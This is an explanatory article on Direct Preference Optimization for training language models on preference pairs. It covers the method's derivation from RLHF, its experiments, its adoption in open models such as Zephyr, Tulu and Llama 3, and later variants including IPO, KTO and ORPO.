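# Direct Preference Optimization by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues: its adoption and the methods that followed

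## What did the DPO paper propose, and how was it first received?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training language models on preference pairs. Each has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another AI model has marked as better. DPO makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, using a single loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell, Christopher Manning, Stefano Ermon and Chelsea Finn at Stanford University introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which they posted on 29 May 2023.

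The paper lists Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell as equal contributors. Rafailov derived the objective and proved its theoretical properties. Sharma led the training and evaluation for two of the three experiments, and Mitchell wrote the first implementation and ran the study with human judges. Manning, Ermon and Finn supervised.

DPO is used in post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. When the paper appeared, the established way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. DPO pursues the same mathematical goal as RLHF but without reinforcement learning.

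### RLHF and why it was hard to reproduce

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The developers then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask people which response in each pair is better, and train a separate reward model to turn those choices into scores. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

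In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher scores. In 2023 that algorithm was usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Because the reward model has only learned from responses like those of the SFT model, it overrates some odd text, and PPO alone would push the model toward that text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and a setting called beta (β) controls the strength of the penalty.

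RLHF is resource-intensive. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) lists four models that must be available at once: the main model being trained, the frozen SFT model, the reward model, and a critic that predicts future reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). The critic is trained alongside the main model, which has to generate new text at every iteration.

Training with PPO was also fragile. The experiments in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used TRL, an open-source library for this kind of training, and the paper describes runs in which the reward suddenly dropped and the model collapsed permanently. A batch size of 128 was too small for stable training and 2,048 was too large. The researchers ran PPO with three random seeds and kept the best result. In July 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* still described stable RLHF training as a puzzle,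 which it attributed to the cost of trial and error and the lack of open implementations. In 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* still listed more than 20 details that mattered for reproducing one early OpenAI result on summarization. It also cited long training times and the difficulty of judging whether an instruction-following model had improved at all.

Large laboratories could meet these demands, but most other groups did without RLHF. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were struggling with open replications in May 2023, and that most "aligned" open models had only been through SFT. One exception was StableVicuna, an open chat model from April 2023 that had been trained with PPO.

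Researchers were already looking for alternatives to PPO. *RRHF*, posted in April 2023, proposed scoring several responses by the probability the model gives them and training with a ranking loss so that the model's ranking would match people's. It needed one or two models instead of PPO's four and reported comparable results on a dialogue dataset. DPO added a derivation of its loss from the RLHF objective itself.

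### Four steps from RLHF to one loss

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for the reward, π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that π itself produces.

**The best model has a known formula.** For any reward, the solution is

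π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula for π_opt multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove that π_opt is the best choice of π, the objective can be rearranged into −β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π_opt. Earlier researchers knew this result, but it had been of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, which is far too many to add up.

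**Turn the formula around.** Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The logarithm in the first term is the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of the response under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The equation now expresses the reward in terms of how much more probable the best model makes a response than the reference model does. The intractable Z(x) remains, but it depends only on the prompt.

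**Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model.** That model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the identical term β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

Every quantity on the right is something a computer can calculate by running two models over two pieces of text.

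**Fit the model to the data.** The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

Training a reward model uses the same loss, with the model's scores in place of DPO's log-ratios. In DPO, beta times the log-ratio serves as an implicit reward, and a language model that fits the preferences under this reward is already the optimal model for it, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model, and each group of such functions contains one that DPO can express.

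The equivalence is exact in theory, but it depends on the assumptions that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose and that training finds the optimum from the available data. With a finite set of preference pairs, DPO and PPO can produce different models, because PPO keeps sampling new responses while DPO trains only on the existing pairs.

### What an update does

For example, with β at 0.1, the paper's default, the chosen response might have a log-ratio of +2 partway through training, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model. The rejected response might have a log-ratio of −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The difference of 5, multiplied by β, gives a scaled margin of 0.5. The modelled preference probability is then σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when the model and its reference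 were identical and both log-ratios were zero. It would fall further if the gap between the log-ratios widened.

With β at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. With a larger β, the model can reach a low loss while moving less from its reference, so β keeps the model near the reference without an explicit penalty. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, −1 and −6 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the chosen response would have become less probable than it was before training.

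The gradient, the direction in which each update moves the model, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each update is scaled by a weight equal to the probability that the model's implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong ordering. In the example the weight is 0.38, and it would have been 0.62 had the two log-ratios been swapped. The weight falls toward zero for pairs the model already orders correctly with great confidence, so training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight can make the model degenerate into producing meaningless text.

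DPO takes a few lines of code to implement. The model generates no text during training, and since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

### The experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The cleanest test used film reviews. A version of GPT-2 had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward and also produced the preference pairs, so the true preferences were known. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and at regular intervals they plotted each model's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. The upper edge of the plot, called the frontier, shows the most reward a method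 achieved for a given amount of drift. DPO's frontier lay above PPO's throughout, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores instead of those from a learned reward model. Both methods had the same objective, and this PPO had perfect information about it, so the gap must come from how well each one optimised. This is good evidence for the paper's central claim, though it comes from a small model, an easy task and the team's own PPO runs.

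Rafailov and colleagues tested summarization on Reddit posts, using human preferences that OpenAI researchers had collected earlier and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J as the model. GPT-4 compared each generated summary with one that a person had written. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). DPO's results declined less as the temperature rose, while PPO's could fall to the level of the untuned model. The researchers also tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries for these articles, and PPO won 26%.

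DPO's four-point lead was small and based on another language model's judgements, and the researchers also checked it against people. Volunteers at Stanford made 272 judgements on summaries from the two methods and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. If those judgements are treated as independent, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the preference is probably real but may be small. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The volunteers agreed with one another on only 65% of these pairs, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them. The two sets of summaries were close in quality by both human and GPT-4 judgements.

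The dialogue experiment provides the least evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and evaluated a single reply at a time. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the chosen responses in the dataset. It roughly matched a compute-intensive alternative in which the SFT model writes 128 replies and a reward model picks the best. But beating the only PPO baseline proves little, because it was a public model that somebody else had trained on the same data, and the researchers could find no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia model. They used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for what good PPO might achieve, which is reasonable but doesn't replace a direct comparison.

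The experiments showed that DPO, a far simpler method, could keep up with PPO as an academic group could run it in 2023. They could not show that DPO would match a well-resourced laboratory's PPO, or that it would work on models ten times larger, on long conversations, or on mathematics and code. Rafailov and colleagues listed larger models as future work, along with how DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model. They also wondered whether a slight late drop in the dialogue results was a sign of over-optimisation.

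### Slow months, then an award

Rafailov and colleagues described the method in their abstract as stable and said it needed no significant tuning of its settings. They also presented the work at an ICML workshop in the summer of 2023, but the models that made DPO well known came more than four months after the paper, as Lambert (2024) notes in *Life after DPO*. Zephyr, that autumn, was the first to attract wide notice.

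The delay was due partly to data and partly to the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. In *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert thought that much of the breakthrough came from simply lowering the learning rate. Zephyr used 5 × 10⁻⁷, while many practitioners start from 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times higher. The DPO paper had already reported using 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's value, so habits from ordinary fine-tuning seem likely to have caused some of the delay. The claim of "no significant tuning" was too generous, because at least one of DPO's few settings needs a value that most people would not have tried.

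DPO's success started an argument about whether reinforcement learning had been necessary, which Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* chronicled. On 21 November Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who had worked on RLHF for years, objected that DPO was poorly suited to initial training on real data because it involves no exploration and no reward. Mitchell and Rafailov replied online within the week. Mitchell offered modifications to address a theoretical critique from Google DeepMind, and Rafailov listed experiments that people should run before declaring a winner. On 1 December Sharma posted new win rates for DPO and two close variants, which were all similar. After some six months of waiting to see DPO validated at all, Lambert thought that no one yet had the evidence to settle the matter.

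On 11 December 2023 NeurIPS (2023), one of the main machine learning conferences, announced its paper awards, chosen from 3,540 accepted papers. DPO was one of two runners-up in the main track, though people often call it a winner. Scale Venture Partners, an investment firm, credited Sharma and Rafailov at an event with "the 2023 NeurIPS Outstanding Paper". The two Outstanding Main Track Papers were a study of privacy auditing and one that questioned whether large models have "emergent" abilities. Finn, DPO's last-listed author, sat on the six-person committee for the main track. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) name the committee in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* and state that it took conflicts of interest into account, but they don't describe how.

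A few weeks after the conference Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, devoted a letter to the paper, *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, and wrote of wanting to give the authors a standing ovation. Much of the letter addressed a question people often asked, whether universities could still do leading research on language models without the computing resources of big technology companies. Ng pointed to the paper as a case where an academic group had replaced a basic component by thinking hard about the mathematics, and suspected that the same paper from a large company would have received enormous publicity. Ng also wrote that DPO achieves RLHF's objective better than most implementations of RLHF, a broad claim for which the paper's best support was the film-review experiment. Ng was "cautiously optimistic" about DPO's future and noted that it was already appearing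 in strong models such as Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

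## Which open models adopted DPO, and why?

The developers of Zephyr-7B, Tulu 2, Llama 3 and Tulu 3 published both their methods and their reasons for using DPO, so these models are the best evidence of why open-model developers adopted it. The models appeared between October 2023 and November 2024 and range from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* also lists Nemotron-4 340B as a model trained with DPO.

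### Zephyr-7B and its data

Before Zephyr, preference data was scarce. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called this the main obstacle to training open models on preferences, since existing datasets were either small or limited to particular tasks. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then compared the four answers, scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. The resulting dataset was at least twice the size of any other open preference dataset they compared it with. Cui and colleagues used it to train a reward model for PPO and best-of-n sampling, and did not use it for DPO.

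Later that month, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Hugging Face, combined this data with DPO. The team started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size. They ran SFT for one epoch (one pass through the data) on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response. Always using the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart. The team chose DPO because it needed no sampling during training, and the AI ratings removed the need for human labels. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

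Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers out of ten. Llama-2-Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and which Meta trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama-2-Chat 70B won 92.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

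DPO accounts for only part of the result. Mistral's chat version of the same base model already scored 6.84 on MT-Bench. In Tunstall and colleagues' tests of each stage, SFT alone gave 6.64 and one epoch of DPO raised that to 7.00, while the AlpacaEval score hardly moved (85.7% to 86.1%). A second round of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.19, so the gain seems to have come from comparing good answers with worse ones rather than just from seeing good ones. A model trained with DPO but no SFT scored only 4.76 and had trouble with the chat format, printing strings of role markers after its answers.

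GPT-4 rated the training data and also judged both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour long answers and models distilled from it. Zephyr was still much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding, and the team did not address safety.

### Tulu 2: the same settings at ten times the size

In November 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried the recipe on larger models in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation". They ran SFT on Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using about 326,000 examples, and then copied Zephyr's DPO stage: UltraFeedback, three epochs, a β of 0.1 and a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They were surprised that training was stable at every size with these settings. The 70B run took about seven days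 on a 512-core system of TPUs, Google's alternative to GPUs.

At 70B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 86.6 to 95.1 and the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89, which was then the best of any open model. Knowledge and coding scores barely changed, and two reasoning scores fell by about two points each. The score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell much further, from 53.6 to 35.8. This lowered the seven-test average from 73.8 to 72.1. Without TydiQA, the average would have risen by about one point, entirely because of AlpacaEval.

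Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop on TydiQA to training data that was mostly English. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the drop grew with model size, from 1.9 points at 7B to 13.5 at 13B and 17.8 at 70B. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may also reflect length, since the 70B model's answers became about 40% longer. Zephyr's answers were longer still, almost twice as long as the 7B Tulu model's.

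The same evaluation found two problems with Zephyr. The model produced toxic output for 64% of prompts designed to elicit hateful text, against 0% for Llama-2-Chat. DPO was probably not the cause, because the 7B Tulu model's rate fell from 7% to 0.5% after DPO on the same data. UltraFeedback also contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark on which Zephyr's reported score was good, so Ivison and colleagues dropped that benchmark when comparing models trained on UltraFeedback.

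Tulu 2 showed that DPO could work at 70 billion parameters. The team chose DPO to reduce engineering effort. They did not run PPO, and listed a comparison of the two methods at scale as future work.

### Llama 3: DPO at a company that could afford PPO

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 even though it had the staff and computers to run PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) presents DPO as part of an effort to keep development manageable, and describes reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale. Meta also tried PPO, and reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. Meta gives no figures for that comparison and doesn't say how much effort it put into tuning PPO, so the result is hard to generalise.

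Meta's procedure was a good deal more elaborate than Zephyr's. It ran six rounds, each with these steps:

1. Annotators talked with the current models, compared two responses at each turn, and marked how strongly they preferred one. They could also edit the better response, which then ranked above both originals.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
3. For each prompt the latest model wrote several responses, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picked the best for the SFT data.
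4. After SFT came DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons and only on pairs with a clear preference.
5. Meta averaged the weights of models from different training runs.

The newest comparisons used responses from recent Llama models, so the pairs were close to on-policy data, which comes from the model being trained. This gave Meta some of the benefit that PPO gets from constant sampling, but Meta sampled between training runs. DPO replaced only the reinforcement learning step. Meta kept the reward model, one of the components DPO was supposed to make unnecessary, and used it to select SFT data.

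Even so, the standard loss caused problems, and Meta made two changes to stabilise it. The first was to mask formatting tokens, such as those that end a response, by leaving them out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected this conflict was the reason.

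The second change added an ordinary likelihood term:

loss = DPO loss + 0.2 · (−log-probability of the chosen response)

Training with the DPO loss alone can make the chosen response less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. The extra term penalises this, and Meta says it also helped the model keep the right format.

Meta kept β at 0.1 but used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times Zephyr's. Evidently, DPO can also work with settings other than those that carried over well from Zephyr to Tulu 2.

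### Tulu 3: DPO as the middle stage

A year after Tulu 2, its team returned to the question with the Llama 3.1 base models in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). They rebuilt the UltraFeedback procedure with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge, and added responses from their own SFT model. This gave about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B. Compared with the original UltraFeedback, the new data raised average scores by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. Adding unique prompts improved results, but making extra pairs from the same prompts did not.

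They used length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen / its length − log-ratio of rejected / its length])

An ordinary log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so long responses can produce larger values. Human and AI judges also tend to prefer long answers. Dividing the log-ratio by the response's length is meant to keep the model from simply learning to write longer answers.

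To choose a method, Lambert and colleagues trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with several algorithms, including SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

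Length-normalised DPO was the only method to beat the starting checkpoint, but it also had the most attempts, and only two of its six settings did so. With the same β and learning rate, it scored 57.3 with one epoch of training and 53.4 with three, a larger difference than the one between ordinary DPO and PPO. Ordinary DPO was run only once, with Zephyr's settings, and ended slightly below the starting checkpoint. The comparison is better evidence that settings matter than that one algorithm is superior.

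Lambert and colleagues later compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower, but they had trained its reward model only once, without tuning it. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. They thought more tuning might well improve PPO, but considered DPO the more efficient choice.

They then used PPO for the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, the model receives a reward only if a program finds its answer correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. In the 405B version, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark that adjusts for length, from 30.4 to 49.8, but the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and the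 AlpacaEval 2 score to 51.4.

### Was it simplicity and stability?

Developers say they chose DPO partly for its low cost, and this is well supported, since DPO needs little code and no sampling. The Tulu 2 team reproduced Zephyr's recipe within weeks, using different hardware and a different codebase. Cheaper runs also leave more time and money for work on data. Lambert and colleagues tried more than a dozen mixtures of preference data for Tulu 3, and said they used DPO partly because repeating such experiments with PPO would be expensive. Lambert considers easier experimentation the most important effect of DPO, and thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

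DPO's simplicity alone can't explain when developers adopted it, because the method was just as simple in the months before they had suitable data and used a low enough learning rate. Mistral 7B, a strong small base model, also came out at about the same time as the UltraFeedback dataset.

Nor was DPO the first simple method. Earlier in May, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had proposed training on preferences with this loss:

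loss = max(0, δ − log P(chosen) + log P(rejected)) − λ · log P(target text)

The first part is positive until the chosen response leads the rejected one by a margin δ. The second part keeps the model close to good text, much like the term Meta later added to DPO, and removes the need to hold a reference model in memory. On Reddit summaries, human judges preferred a SLiC-HF model with 770 million parameters to OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. The SLiC-HF summaries were somewhat longer, and the two models were similar after accounting for length.

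SLiC-HF nevertheless did not catch on, which Lambert attributes to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". The details suggest that effectiveness mattered a lot. The 66% result came from a version that sampled new summaries and ranked them with a separate 11-billion-parameter model, which made it much more complicated than DPO. The direct version trained on existing human comparisons, as DPO does, but its outputs kept getting longer and never stabilized. Zhao and colleagues recommended this version for quick experiments. They also tested only summarization with T5, an older type of model, so chatbot developers had no example to copy. SLiC-HF shows that a short loss function was not enough for wide adoption, but because the direct version was unstable, it is weaker evidence against stability as a cause of DPO's adoption.

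DPO was stable in the sense that runs usually finished, but they still needed tuning to produce good results. None of the four teams describes the sort of permanent collapse that researchers had seen with PPO. However, Llama 3 needed two fixes, and the Tulu 3 scores varied by more than ten points with the settings. At 70B, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average score by about three points on one data mixture and reduced it by one and a half on another.

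UltraFeedback helps explain when DPO became popular. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were both trained on it, Tulu 3's data was modeled on it, and researchers kept using it for years. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2025) still describes the Zephyr team's method of pairing the top-scored answer with a random one of the other three. But UltraFeedback's creators had shown that it also worked for PPO, so it can't explain why people preferred DPO.

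Researchers were already using Hugging Face's TRL library for PPO, and by 2024 Lambert and colleagues were citing it as a standard implementation of DPO. It probably mattered most to small groups that would not have written their own training code. Six of the seven people credited with TRL also co-wrote the Zephyr paper, and the Zephyr team released its models, processed data, code and full settings in a public repository called the alignment handbook. The Tulu 2 team took the data and settings from Zephyr but did not train with TRL.

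Some models scored higher than the DPO models but had less influence, which shows how much a published recipe mattered. Xwin-LM 70B came out in September 2023 and scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval than Tulu 2 later did. Its developers said they had used RLHF but, as Lambert notes, they published no paper and no details. Starling, a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning, reached 8.09 on MT-Bench, well above Zephyr's 7.34. These scores gave open developers good reason to stay with reinforcement learning, but DPO gave them a recipe they could copy in an afternoon on hardware that a university might have.

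Personal connections also helped the method spread. Nathan Lambert worked on Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, and is also a main source for the history of DPO's adoption. Mitchell and Rafailov advised the Zephyr and Tulu 2 teams, and Sharma advised the Zephyr team. The three projects are therefore not independent confirmations that DPO was the best choice. Llama 3 comes closest to independent confirmation, because Meta had its own data, infrastructure and experience with RLHF, and still cited DPO's lower cost and simpler development.

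## What do IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change, and do the changes help?

SimPO, which the Tulu 3 team tried but did not adopt, is one of many methods that researchers built on DPO. Lambert calls these methods direct alignment algorithms. Like DPO, they train a model on preference data with a single loss and no reinforcement learning. The origin of the term "direct alignment algorithms" is unclear. Rafailov and co-authors used it in the title of a 2024 paper, while Lambert describes it as a personal label that "didn't stick much".

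IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO all appeared between 2023 and May 2024. Their creators disagreed about what was wrong with DPO, and each group reported improving on it.

### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023 because they thought DPO could overfit. A typical preference dataset has one judgment per pair, so the chosen response wins 100% of the time in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows without limit. According to the summary of this argument in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), DPO then fits the pairs at the expense of the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*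 (2024) adds that DPO removed an important restraint on overfitting, the separate reward model used in RLHF.

Azar and colleagues changed the objective. Instead of a reward, IPO maximises the probability p that a response beats one from a fixed comparison model, minus the usual KL penalty. RLHF fits the same form if the log-odds of winning, log[p / (1 − p)], replace p. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability, so IPO gains little from making a near-certain win more certain. The "identity" in the name refers to using p as it is. The new objective leads to a squared loss:

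loss = (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between log-ratios, 1/(2β), is 5. In the earlier example the log-ratios were +2 and −3, a gap of exactly 5, so the IPO loss is zero and that pair no longer changes the model. The DPO loss is still 0.47, and further DPO training widens the gap. If the gap reached 8, IPO would narrow it toward 5.

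IPO limits only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response can still become less probable during training, as with DPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that zero loss also doesn't guarantee that the model prefers the chosen response, because IPO's target is a fixed distance from the reference model's own gap. If the reference model made the rejected response 3,000 times as probable as the chosen one, a shift of 5 in the log-probability gap would leave it about 20 times as probable.

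The original evidence for IPO was modest. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic bandit experiment, a toy problem in which the learner chooses among actions and writes no text. DPO overfitted in this experiment and IPO did not. The result supports the mathematical argument, but it doesn't show how much overfitting matters for a language model that sees each pair one to three times. IPO remains useful in theoretical work. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) builds on IPO because the method's exact solution separates the effect of the reference model from that of how developers sampled the responses.

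### KTO: single ratings instead of pairs

DPO needs comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *KTO* that such comparisons are scarce and expensive, while judgements of a single answer as good or bad are cheaper and quicker to collect. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from these single judgements.

The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. KTO applies a similar curve to the log-ratio of each response:

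good response: loss = λ_good · [1 − σ(β · (log-ratio − z))]

bad response: loss = λ_bad · [1 − σ(β · (z − log-ratio))]

The reference point z is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. Measuring the drift properly would require new samples, so KTO pairs each prompt with a response to another prompt in the same batch and averages the log-ratios. If the model makes all text like the good example more probable, z rises too and the loss hardly improves, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good example.

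The two λ weights let developers compensate for having many more examples of one kind, good or bad, than the other. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO leaves out loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually worked best when the total weight of the good examples was equal to or somewhat greater than that of the bad ones.

DPO gives the most weight to the model's mistakes, but KTO's curve flattens in both directions. A response labelled good therefore has almost no influence on training if the model gives it a much lower probability than the reference model does. This protects the model from mislabelled data but can also cause it to ignore difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

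Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the same data by splitting existing preference pairs into separate good and bad examples for KTO. They trained Zephyr's SFT model for one epoch on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5%, DPO 40.0% and the SFT model 39.0%. KTO also led DPO by 52.6% to 44.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but by less than a point on tests of knowledge and coding. When they kept only one response per prompt, which halved the data, KTO still scored 50.0% on GSM8K. With Llama 7B, KTO beat DPO even after they discarded up to 90% of the good responses.

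KTO's lead over DPO on GSM8K is large, but DPO improved on the SFT model by only one point there, so DPO may not have been a strong baseline. The learning rate did not favour KTO, because every method used DPO's default and KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times that rate. When GPT-4 judged general answers from models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO after SFT was only competitive with DPO after SFT.

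Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data made up of ratings of single responses, especially when good and bad examples are imbalanced. They expect DPO to work better for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### ORPO: preference training inside SFT

In March 2024, Hong, Lee and Thorne questioned the need for separate stages in *ORPO*. When they ran SFT on a 350-million-parameter model using only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data, the rejected responses also became more probable. The two kinds of response share much of their style, and the SFT loss does not penalize the rejected ones.

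Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds such a term to SFT:

loss = SFT loss on chosen + λ · (−log σ(log-odds of chosen − log-odds of rejected))

The odds are P / (1 − P), where P is the model's average probability per token, a geometric mean over the response. Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are then 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the added term is −log 0.6, or 0.51. With λ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the term adds 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.69 from SFT. They wanted a mild penalty because penalizing rejected responses heavily while the model is still learning the basic task can damage its output.

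ORPO trains on preference pairs but needs no reference model and no earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. It takes two forward passes per pair, both through the model being trained. DPO takes those two plus two more through the reference model. Computing and storing DPO's reference log-probabilities before training narrows the difference.

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone and compared it with Zephyr. The ORPO model won 11.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and Zephyr won 11.0%, each with a standard error of about one point. Training on a cleaned version of the data raised the ORPO model's score to 12.2%. That version scored 7.32 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for Zephyr. ORPO saved effort by matching Zephyr in a single training stage, but the scores don't show that it produced a better model.

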